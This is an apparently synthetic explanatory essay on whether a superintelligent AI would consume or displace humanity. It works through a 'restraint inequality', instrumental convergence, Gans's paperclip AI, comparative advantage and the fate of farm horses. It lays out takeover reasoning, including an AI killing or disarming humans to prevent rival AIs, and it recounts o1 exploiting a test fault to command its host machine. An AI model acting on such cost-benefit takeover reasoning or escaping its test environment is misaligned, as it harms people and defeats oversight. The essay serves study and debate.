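# Whether a more intelligent population consumes a less intelligent one, and what restrains it

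## What it means for a stronger population to consume a weaker one

To consume a population means to use up its members, by eating or dismantling them, or to take the land and energy they live on. A far more capable population can often do this to a less capable one. Sometimes it does, and sometimes it holds back although nothing obvious prevents it.

Three cases bear on this question. The first is human dominance of other species, which has lasted long enough to leave a historical record. The second, known from physiology, is the body, in which the brain does all the thinking but shares one blood supply with the other organs and does not use them up. The third is a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, which might one day have the same relation to humans that humans have to other species. This third case so far rests on argument, much of it by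 analogy with the other two.

### The gorilla problem

The best-known modern form of the question comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in 2016, he remarked that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, the now endangered apes would probably wish they had not. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls this the gorilla problem. Campanella (2024), retelling it for general readers, adds that the human line branched off by accident from the ancestors of today's gorillas some ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans evolved much bigger brains and now decide where gorillas can live.

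This worry goes back at least to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society destroys its machines for fear of what they might become. Alan Turing cited the novel in a 1951 lecture when he predicted that thinking machines would at some stage take control.

Strictly, the gorilla problem is about losing control, which a population can survive. Gorillas lost their say over the future long ago, but they still exist. According to The Next Web's review of his book, Russell asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" beside machines of substantially greater intelligence. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) similarly lists the risk that humans may be unable to control an AI that has a decisive strategic advantage over them. Concluding that the stronger population would consume the weaker one requires a further premise about what the stronger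 one wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) finds it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity "if it wanted to", which leaves open whether it would want to.

Such a machine's goals are a separate matter from its intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" by ability alone, as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a law paper, similarly separates a control problem (whether humans could contain or switch off a system more capable than themselves) from an alignment problem (whether its goals would stay consistent with human values).

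A misaligned machine can do harm without rebelling, by doing what its makers told it to do rather than what they meant. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and starved because he had forgotten to exclude his food. In one of Russell's examples, someone asks a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible, and the system induces tumours in every living human so that it can run the trials in parallel.

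It is easier to feel how hard it would be to get the goals right if we imagine being the ones aligned. Conitzer supposes that ants were once able to align humans with their interests, and writes the memoirs of the resulting humans. One of them builds bridges for his colony and runs at an anteater with a spear. Conitzer looks for a version that the ants could call a success and finds none completely satisfactory.

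### Intelligence and power

Russell (2022) poses a conundrum in *If We Succeed*: human intelligence gives humans power over other species, and humans will build more intelligent systems, so they must somehow keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. This argument moves from intelligence to power, which *If We Succeed* defines separately. Russell measures a machine's intelligence by how well its choices are likely to serve its goals, while power is the ability to reach one's goals whatever others want or do. Only the definition of power requires success despite opposition. A chess program, for example, can play extremely well and still be unable to stop a person from unplugging it.

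In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the inference from greater intelligence to greater power. Bostrom argues that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their great power over the physical world. Davis replies that the much larger increase over the preceding hundreds of millions of years had no such effect. Bostrom also expects a supercomputer to compare to a human as a human does to a mouse. Davis asks what follows if the comparison is closer to that between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't control how mice live.

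The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, replied in 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI argues that Davis reads Bostrom too strongly, because a decisive advantage doesn't require omnipotence. Humans have such an advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has plenty of limits. MIRI also disputes the size of the gap. Electronic hardware could in principle run at least a million times faster than a brain, and at that speed a scientist would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had already objected that running faster only saves time, but MIRI replies that the time saved is the reason for concern.

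This seems right as a reply to the elephant comparison, since an elephant has no comparable advantage over a mouse. But MIRI concedes that if a breakthrough needs a huge particle accelerator, building the accelerator may take longer than thinking of it. This limit matters more for consumption than for science, because taking over another population's land and energy is physical work. Faster thinking shortens the planning but doesn't make the digging any faster.

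In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter argued that the people of 20,000 years ago were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to their descendants with writing and computers. Another replied that those people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. These points can both be true if a threshold of intelligence let humans accumulate tools and written knowledge, which then produced most of human power. On this account, a newly built superintelligence would have to acquire skills and equipment before it had much power, though it could start from everything humans have already written down.

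None of this requires ranking all minds on a single scale. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. So humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every respect, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. The outcome depends on the difference in power, so "stronger" and "weaker" refer to that difference from here on.

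A population that consumes all its neighbours could still die out from internal causes. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that the long-term value of general intelligence to its owners is uncertain, and that humans may overrate it as a cheetah, if it could reason, would overrate speed.

### Four ways to treat a weaker population

A stronger population can do several things with a weaker one, and everyday life has an example of each.

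- Direct consumption: the bodies are the resource. A family eats a chicken.
- Displacement: the strong take the habitat or the income, and the weak die without being a target. A builder lays a car park over a meadow, and the voles that lived there starve.
- Extraction: the strong keep the weak alive in order to take part of what they produce. A beekeeper harvests honey.
- Neglect: the strong neither take anything nor look after anyone. Spiders live in the cellar because nobody has a reason to go down there.

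The chicken and the voles are consumed, while the bees and the spiders live. The beekeeper has a reason to protect the hive from disease, because the beekeeper profits from it. The spiders get no help and last only until somebody wants the cellar. The strong spare the weak when they leave them enough to live on although they could take it, as when the builder moves the car park to save the meadow. The builder gives something up to do this, unlike the householder who ignores the spiders.

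Only some of these kinds of consumption require hostility, even if hostility means only acting against someone on purpose. Whoever eats the chicken has to catch it, and the beekeeper has to open the hive while the bees resist, but the builder need not know that the voles exist. None of these kinds requires malice. Russell's Scientific American article gives an example of direct consumption without malice, in which a domestic robot cooks the family cat for dinner because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value.

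Most of the AI scenarios, however, describe displacement. In *Human Compatible*, a machine instructed to reverse the acidification of the oceans finds a catalyst that works, but people suffocate because the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell warned that human civilisation could become "collateral damage" in the development of systems able to overpower their makers (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Even Davis, who thinks the danger is overblown, describes Bostrom's scenario in similar terms. A machine whose only goal is to prove a theorem about prime numbers gathers up the Earth's resources, and then the galaxy's, to build more computers. These scenarios rest on the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as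 resources and safety from interference.

### The restraint inequality

The arguments about restraint are easier to compare once they share a notation. The strong gain by consuming the weak when

$$R + D > C + V + P + wL$$

The left side is what the stronger population gains by consuming the weaker one, and the right side is what it loses. This is only a way to compare the two, not a law from the literature, and it doesn't predict the values. All the quantities are in whatever unit the stronger population cares about. The example below uses fictitious figures in thousands of dollars. A farmer is thinking of ploughing up a meadow full of wild bees.

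| Symbol | Meaning | In the meadow |
|---|---|---|
| R | worth of the resources that consumption frees | 100, the value of the land under crops |
| D | danger that consumption removes | 2, the cost of stings to farm workers |
| C | cost of taking | 30, to clear and drain the ground |
| V | present value of what the weak supply if the strong keep them | 60, for pollinating the orchard next door |
| P | expected penalty from others | 5, a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 50 |
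| L | loss to the weak | 200 |
| w | weight the strong give to that loss | 0.02 |

V needs a word of explanation. The bees' work is worth 3 a year, and at an interest rate of 5% an income of 3 a year for ever is worth 3/0.05 = 60 today. A less patient farmer, who discounts the future at 10%, would value the same bees at 30. The weight w runs from 0, for a farmer to whom the bees' loss means nothing, to 1, for one who minds it as much as a loss of his own. (What 200 means to a bee is anybody's guess. The number has to come from somewhere, and w multiplies whatever error it contains.)

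The left side is 102, and the right side is 30 + 60 + 5 + 0.02 × 200 = 99. The farmer gains 3 by ploughing, and the bees lose their meadow. If w were 0.04, the right side would be 103 and the meadow would stay. The two sides are equal when w is 0.035, because the other terms on the right add up to 95 and the remaining 7 is 3.5% of 200.

Now suppose a machine becomes available that pollinates the orchard equally well for 1 a year. The bees then save the farmer only 1 a year, and V falls from 60 to 20. The costs other than care drop to 55, and w would have to exceed 0.235 to save the meadow, nearly seven times the previous threshold. The farmer is no greedier than before, but he would have to care more to spare the meadow because the bees are less useful to him.

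The same terms distinguish the four treatments. Neglect occurs when R + D is smaller than C alone, so taking is not worth the effort. Extraction depends on a large V. In displacement, w is often zero only because the stronger population never considered the weaker one.

These terms also help classify the disputes. People who think a powerful agent takes whatever it can use are claiming that the right side shrinks as the power gap widens, because taking requires less effort, machines replace what the weak supply, and nobody remains who could punish the strong. People who expect usefulness to protect the weak are relying on V, and those who trust in other powers and laws are relying on P. If the strong and the weak can survive only together, like a brain and its body, V includes the strong party's own life. Arguments based on care concern w, the only term on the right that greater power does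 not by itself reduce. How much an AI would give up by sparing the Earth, when it could build in the rest of the solar system, is a question about the size of R.

If the weak can fight back, both C and D rise, because the same weapons that deter an attack also give the strong a reason to strike first. A wider gap between the two populations removes both the deterrent and that reason to strike first.

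This accounting treats the stronger population as a single decision-maker, but humans never decided collectively what to do about gorillas. Loggers and hunters weighed their own gains and losses without including a zoologist's w, so consumption can benefit a logger even when it is a net loss for humans as a whole. Some people also hold that killing is wrong whatever it gains. They refuse to weigh L at all, so no value of w describes them properly.

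Finally, the inequality covers only the choice between taking everything and taking nothing, while most real taking happens piece by piece. Applying it to each additional hectare corrects this. The stronger population then stops when taking the next hectare would use more resources than it would yield. By then the weaker population may be reduced to a remnant, without anyone having considered the loss of the whole.

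## The view that a powerful agent takes whatever it can use

On the bleakest answer to the question, a strong enough population consumes a weaker one unless it specifically wants not to. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, including one that gives no weight to the weak.
2. More matter and energy make almost any goal easier to reach.
3. The weak consist of matter and energy, and they live on more of both.
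4. A strong agent that is indifferent to the weak therefore takes their bodies, their land or their sunlight.

In the restraint inequality, w can be zero at any level of intelligence, and R is almost never zero. The conclusion holds only if C, V and P are also small, which defenders of this view expect once the gap in power is wide enough.

### Any goal at any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could have plenty of that skill and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom thinks such an AI would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

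Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence is meant to answer the objection that a truly intelligent being would see that destroying others is wrong. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them will act on them, an agent could plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he can still be an excellent planner.

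The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom says it doesn't imply that any particular goal is easy to build in. So it removes one reason to expect w to rise with intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect that w will be zero, which depends on how people make the AI.

### Why most goals call for resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with harmless goals can still do harm. He wrote that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He expects such systems to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

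Bostrom turned this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some means help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, not because they have a drive to file them. An AI could likewise collect energy because it is useful for its other goals.

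The words "many" and "wide range" allow for exceptions. For example, an AI whose only goal was to leave a certain valley untouched would have no use for the valley's timber.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) express the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the universe into separate regions. An agent acts in each region, and resources it gains in one let it do more in the others. It adds up how much it values the final state of every region and picks the plan with the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

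Now suppose that stripping a region yields more resources than it uses up. Let U₁ be the best result the agent can get in all the other regions with those resources, and U₀ the best it can get there without them. Let Δ be the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and the worst state of the region itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes resources from the region if

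$$U_1 > U_0 + \Delta$$

If the agent is indifferent to the region, Δ is zero, so any useful gain is enough. This condition is close to the restraint inequality without D, V and P. U₁ − U₀ corresponds to R − C, and Δ is the most that the agent's own concern for the region can subtract from that gain.

Their toy example, the Bit Universe, shows that concern may not help. Each region is a row of symbols, 0 or 1. The agent can burn a symbol, which leaves a dead X and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may value them differently in each region. Suppose there are two regions of four symbols. Humans live in the first, which reads 0101, and they like it that way. The second is uninhabited and reads 0000. Each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent.

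| Worth of each 1 in the human region | Human region afterwards | Empty region afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 |
| 0.1 | XXXX | 1111 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1XXX |

The agent has to burn a symbol for each symbol it changes, so it can get only two 1s in the empty region without energy from the human region, and four with it. When each human 1 is worth 0.1, the whole human region is worth at most 0.4. Sparing it then yields at most 2.4, which is less than 4, so the humans lose everything. When each human 1 is worth 2, the agent uses the empty region's energy to improve the human region, but it does so by its own standard, and the humans still lose their 0101. Similarly, a landowner who loves neat lawns may care a great deal about a meadow and mow it, leaving the bees without it. The w in the restraint inequality therefore has to measure concern for the loss as the weak suffer it.

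Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent that can mine the asteroids can also strip the Earth, and will do both unless stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. They are answering some critics who say that a superintelligence would find far more elsewhere. They estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds roughly 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Collecting the living matter would therefore provide a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight. This gain is small, but the argument requires only that it exceed the resources used to collect it.

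The same model allows for trade, though only while trade brings the agent more than taking would.

The model's main weakness is that its agent always finds the best possible plan, which no real system does. The agent also stands outside the world it acts on and has no rivals of similar strength. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model is simple, and suggest avoiding its conclusion by building systems that don't maximise anything or by giving systems goals that include what humans want. The theorems therefore describe what a real AI would have reason to do if it could work out how, but they don't show how close it would come to doing it.

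### The rival that humans could build

The AI could kill people without attacking them. If it encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of a star's light, the Earth freezes unless the AI leaves a gap for sunlight to reach it.

Defenders of the bleak view also argue that a superintelligence would have a reason to kill humans even if nothing on Earth were worth taking, because people who have just built one superintelligence can build another. The second AI might endanger the first, even if humans alone may not. Killing the humans could be easier than protecting everything the first AI builds from whatever they produce next.

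This danger is the term D. A weak population's weapons matter less as the gap in power widens, but its ability to create a strong rival does not shrink in the same way. The first AI could, however, remove the danger without killing the people, perhaps by confiscating their computers and destroying the factories that make advanced chips. If that works reliably and takes few resources, killing them would remove only the small remaining danger, such as a hidden laboratory. So the argument from rivals is a strong reason to expect an indifferent AI to disarm humans, but a weaker reason to expect it to kill them, unless monitoring billions of people forever takes more resources than killing them.

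### The jungle economy

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy that has a ranking by strength in place of property rights. Anyone can take anything from anyone weaker without using up any resources, and the weak cannot join forces. A jungle equilibrium is a division of goods in which no agent wants and is able to take what a weaker agent holds. Such a division results if the strongest agent chooses the best bundle it can consume, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking.

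Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *No Prices No Games!*, give a simple version with a single pie, in which each agent has an ideal amount and would rather not have more. Suppose instead that a lion, a hyena and a jackal, in that order of strength, find a carcass with 100 kg of meat on it. The hyena wants 30 kg and the jackal wants 40 kg. (The appetites are invented for the arithmetic.)

| Lion's appetite | Lion gets | Hyena gets | Jackal gets |
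|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 80 kg | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| No limit | 100 | 0 | 0 |

How much the jackal eats depends only on how soon the lion and the hyena have had enough, not on its own needs. All three divisions are also efficient in the economist's sense, because no animal could get a better meal without another getting a worse one. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that outcomes in the jungle are efficient in this sense, much as they are in a market, so efficiency alone does not guarantee the weak a share.

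The model depends on a limit to how much each agent can consume. Piccione and Rubinstein say that without it the model would be uninteresting, because "the strongest agent gets all the resources". They defend the limit by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. They treat the desire for ever greater wealth as a different kind of desire, for status or for influence over how society divides its resources, and leave it out, as standard market models do. The limit is reasonable for people and lions, which can eat only so much, but an AI has no such bodily limit, so any limit on its consumption would have to come from its goals.

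In the jungle, taking uses up no resources and nobody can punish it. The basic model has no production, so the strong lose no future supplies by taking, and the agents care only about their own shares. C, P, V and w are therefore all zero. That leaves only R, which reaches zero only when the strong are full. Rubinstein calls the model a rhetorical exercise and asks audiences to imagine attending a first lecture at the "University of the Jungle". He wants economics students to notice the assumptions behind the market model. The jungle is therefore not evidence that the strong behave this way, but it does show that if they do, only satiety limits what they take from the weak.

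### An AI in the jungle

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) adds an AI to this jungle. The AI wants to make paperclips, as in Bostrom's well-known example, and the humans around it have strengths from 0 to 1. If the AI is stronger than every human and could still use more resources even when it held all of them, the only equilibrium is that it takes everything.

Gans argues that the second condition can hold even though people make paperclips from metal and a paperclip machine has no initial use for forests. The AI can invest in ways of making paperclips from other materials, and it keeps investing as long as one more unit spent on technology brings in more than one unit of usable resources. An AI that can improve its methods may eventually be able to use almost anything as raw material.

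Gans then drops the assumption that the AI starts out strong. It has to pay for its strength, and it chooses the level y that leaves it with the most resources:

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

Here f(s) is the resources that humans of strength s own, and c(y) is the resources the AI uses to reach strength y. The AI reaches maximum strength if every increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses.

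For example, suppose that human property adds up to 10 units, spread evenly over levels of strength from 0 to 1. If reaching strength y requires 4y² units, the AI gains from every increase in strength up to the maximum. It takes all 10 units, uses 4 and keeps 6. If reaching strength y requires 10y² units, the AI stops gaining at y = 0.5. It then takes 5 units from the weaker half of humanity, uses 2.5 and leaves the stronger half alone, so the higher requirement protects only the people who are hard to overpower.

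The AI also starts with nothing, and each step must use resources it has already taken, so the first step must require none. Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose the AI would persuade people to hand over resources, or would get them by trading services.

Gans's most original result, however, is that a paperclip AI may choose not to seek power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power is one such speciality. To become strong, the paperclip AI would have to switch on a helper whose goal is power. The helper would soon be the stronger of the two and would use everything it could seize to gain more power, including the paperclip AI's own resources, so no more paperclips would be made. The paperclip AI therefore has the same trouble controlling its helper as humans have controlling it, and if it is intelligent enough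 to see this, it never switches the helper on. It can still use research helpers, which have no power to take anything. Gans concludes that such an AI would get resources only by voluntary trade, so it could not make humans worse off.

This reassurance depends on the assumption that an AI cannot grow stronger by itself. Gans argues for this assumption from the advantages of specialisation, but those show only that a specialist helper would gain power faster. An AI that was content to gain power slowly could do the work itself. Gans also considers an "integrated" AI that learns new abilities while keeping its original goal. He accepts that such an AI would take everything under the conditions of his earlier results, and says his paper can't settle whether one is possible.

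The AI might also make a helper that it can trust. Gans considers a helper whose goal is to fetch resources for the paperclip AI. He replies that it could never be sure its work was finished, so it might keep gathering power in case it needed more. That may be right for a helper with a newly written goal. But Bostrom points out that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves. If the goal is that there be more paperclips, whoever makes them, then a duplicate wants precisely what the original wants and there is nothing to fight over. (Duplicates that each wanted to make the paperclips personally would be rivals.)

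Even if a paperclip AI were too cautious to build a power-seeking system, a government might also build one on purpose, for war. Gans says his paper is not a call for complacency. His argument holds if passing on goals is as hard for AIs as it is for humans, but the ability to copy themselves is probably enough to make it easier for AIs.

### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun raise a different objection, based on biology. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates. In their view, intelligence doesn't produce that urge any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over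 mates. They add that AI never went through natural selection, so it has no survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Much of Zador and LeCun's argument agrees with the orthogonality thesis, since they also hold that intelligence supplies the means and leaves the goal open. They differ from the bleak view over what happens after someone sets a goal. On that view, an AI protects itself and gathers resources because both help with its task, just as a builder clears a meadow to make room for a house, without any urge to dominate the voles living there. Zador and LeCun rule out an urge to dominate, but they do not discuss whether an AI would do these things because they are useful for its task.

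The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI will evolve by natural selection as companies compete, because AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy the traits of those that do well. He concluded that selfish systems would win. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that this selection is more like dog breeding. Breeders have produced many docile breeds by deciding which dogs reproduce. Developers likewise decide which AI systems get a successor, and they can weed out those that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

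Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred dogs to fight and an army might do the same with AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. Their paper responds well to the claim that evolution will make AI selfish by default, but the bleak view never relied on that claim, and they put instrumental convergence outside the paper's scope. If AI is bred, the traits it develops depend on what its breeders reward, and AI companies reward systems that solve difficult problems.

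### An AI that wants little

If satiety is all that protects the weak in the jungle, an AI with modest wants would be safe to live beside. Such an AI might use only a few gigawatts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, responds to this hope in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Part of his answer is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on.

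The rest of the argument is about training. Developers who train an AI on harder and harder problems reward it for noticing errors, backing up and trying another way, so by default it learns not to give up. Yudkowsky's example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on computer security exercises. In one exercise, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network and found that a second fault let it give commands to the machine running the test. It then started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

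Yudkowsky compares such an agent to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without having any feelings about pawns. A version that let its opponent have a few pawns would be more complicated to write.

These examples show that training can make an AI persist at a task, but not that it will want unlimited resources. Stockfish doesn't try to acquire anything outside the game, and o1 had no further use for the machine once it had the text. Yudkowsky's argument also requires that some of an AI's goals have no upper limit, and he gives two reasons to expect this. First, companies advertise that their systems will cure cancer and ageing, and there is always a little more profit in solving more problems. Second, training may leave an AI with a hundred wants, and if just one of them can always use a bit more energy, the AI has a reason to take all the sunlight.

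Even a limited goal may lead an agent to keep taking resources. Gans describes Bostrom's example of an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be perfectly certain that it has counted correctly, so it may turn ever more matter into computers to check. This follows only if the AI puts no value on saving effort, since otherwise it would stop checking once another recount was not worth the effort.

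The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent could "satisfice", accepting any plan that is good enough. Yudkowsky objects that building a tireless servant might also be good enough, and could even be the laziest option. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point. Satisficing therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, but it may still work, because an agent that accepts any adequate plan has no special reason to choose building a servant. Researchers have proposed other ways of limiting an AI's ambition, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought in 2016 that nobody yet knew how to do it reliably.

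An AI's modest behaviour today is also weak evidence of what it would want with more power. Yudkowsky imagines an easygoing friend who shows no wish to rule the universe. Nobody has ever offered it to him, so his lack of interest is untested.

The jungle model cannot show how far training produces open-ended goals in real AI systems. But underestimating this is a worse mistake than overestimating it. If most AIs want little and one very strong AI wants everything, the others' modest goals protect nobody unless those AIs can combine against the strong one, and the model assumes there are no coalitions.

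## The view that the weak are kept because they are useful

Unlike the agents in the jungle economy, real populations produce things, and a stronger population that destroys its suppliers has to do their work itself or go without what they produced. This is the term V in the restraint inequality, and it can protect the weak even if w is zero.

### Comparative advantage

The best-known argument that the weak will always be useful goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who set out the principle of comparative advantage in 1817. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than its trading partner would. Even a producer who is slower at making everything can have such an advantage. So a superintelligence that outperformed humans at every task could still gain by leaving some tasks to them and buying the results.

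Yudkowsky gives a good example of comparative advantage in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, though he rejects using the principle to predict that humans will be safe. In his example, two countries make hotdogs and buns, and one of them, Freedonia, is faster at both.

| | 10 hotdogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

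Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26 hours and Sylvania works 3 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 50. With trade, Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs. It makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs in 16 + 9 = 25 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours. Both countries eat the same amount as before, but Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

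The arithmetic is correct. Both countries gain from the trade because Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hotdog, while Sylvania could bake only 1.5. When they swap two buns for one hotdog, each country gets the goods it imports with less work than it would take to make them.

If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both tasks, this ratio would stay the same and both countries would still gain from the same swap, but Freedonia would save 3.6 seconds instead of an hour.

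### What the theorem leaves out

Labour is the only input in this example. The Sylvanians need no fields for wheat or pigs, and they go on living whether or not anyone buys their hotdogs. Yudkowsky objects to this assumption that everyone's labour goes on existing. The theorem compares trading with not trading, but not with taking the other party's land.

Suppose Sylvania's fields would save Freedonia five hours of work, while the trade saves it one. Even on the best terms for Freedonia that Sylvania could accept without a loss, 20 hotdogs for the same 30 buns, the trade would save only four hours. Freedonia therefore gains more by taking the fields, unless conquering them takes too much effort. Yudkowsky makes this point about the European settlement of the Americas, where the labour of the Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land they lived on.

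The theorem guarantees that Sylvania does at least as well by trading as it would alone. But this keeps the Sylvanians alive only if they could survive without trade, which requires land of their own. Without land, they depend on wages. *On comparative advantage and AGI* says that comparative advantage alone "doesn't mean you get to eat", because the market wage can be lower than what a worker needs. A Sylvanian makes one hotdog an hour, and Freedonia will never pay more than 2.25 buns for it. If a landless Sylvanian needs three buns for each hour of work, he will starve even if he works full time.

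### Working horses after the tractor

Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) raises the case of horses. They presumably had a comparative advantage in something after engines arrived, but most of them disappeared anyway.

Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, put the number of horses and mules on American farms at almost 26 million in 1920 and less than 3.4 million in 1958. The number fell by 44% in the two decades to 1940, by 46% in the next ten years, and by 57% in the eight years after that. Meanwhile, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to census figures that Southeast AgNet (2026) reports. The history site ANCHOR notes that the government had stopped counting draft mules in North Carolina by 1959.

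Farmers switched because tractors worked faster and often more cheaply. Csorba cites a 1943 study by James Brooks and Frank Barlow, who found that using a tractor instead of mules cut operating expenses for some tasks by up to half.

Horses lasted longest where a tractor didn't pay, mainly on small cotton and tobacco plots in the South. In 1956 horse-drawn planters still covered about 12% of the acreage that farmers sowed with corn and cotton planters. Horses kept a niche, as one would expect from comparative advantage, but it was far too small to support 26 million animals. About two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days that year, though they had to feed the animals all year.

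Fewer horses means less demand for hay, which makes a horse cheaper to feed, but this wasn't enough to stop the decline. A horse also takes up pasture, a stable and the farmer's time, and these don't become less valuable just because there are fewer horses. For most farmers, V had fallen below the value of what they freed by getting rid of the animal, and this could happen even if they cared about their horses as much as their grandparents had.

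Yudkowsky writes of horses going to glue factories. Csorba's figures show that many became animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. From 1948 to 1958, federally inspected plants slaughtered about 40 horses and mules for animal food for every 100-animal drop in the farm population, compared with only 6 in 1940. The rest of the decline presumably came from other slaughterhouses and from owners who didn't breed replacements for old animals that died. A population can therefore shrink by nearly nine-tenths in under forty years without anyone setting out to destroy it.

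Horses did not die out, and their numbers have recovered somewhat. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* dates the low point to the 1970s and gives 3.7 million horses, mules and donkeys on farms in 2002. Many people now keep horses because they enjoy riding them. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 reply to this debate, suggests that the horse's old job shaped what people value. If so, an animal's usefulness can create an affection that remains after people stop needing its work, though the horses that benefited were descendants of the few that people kept.

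The economist Maxwell Tabarrok thinks humans will fare better than horses did. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* he gives three reasons: engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but AIs are not perfect substitutes for humans; horses could not use new technology to become more productive; and humans will own the AIs and spend the proceeds on things other humans make. He returned to the comparison in *What About The Horses?* (2025) because so many readers had raised it.

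The census years don't fit the claim about substitutes very well. For decades, tractors were a poor substitute for horses on small tobacco plots, which delayed the horses' decline but didn't prevent it. Technology also made horses more productive, since a horse pulling a mechanical planter sows more than a horse and a man with a bag of seed. But Tabarrok is right that humans can adapt in ways that horses couldn't, because humans can choose their own tools. His strongest reason is ownership, since a horse that owned the farm wouldn't have been harmed by tractors. But this reason assumes that AIs will respect human property, which is in doubt when the AIs are stronger.

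### Trading with ants

Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that ants could do plenty of useful work for humans. This is a reply to people who doubt that an AI would trade with humans, and who often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, find leaks or mend small cracks, and farmers have used them against pests since about 400 AD. Hardly any of this work can be obtained by force, because killing an ant yields only its body and a crumb of food.

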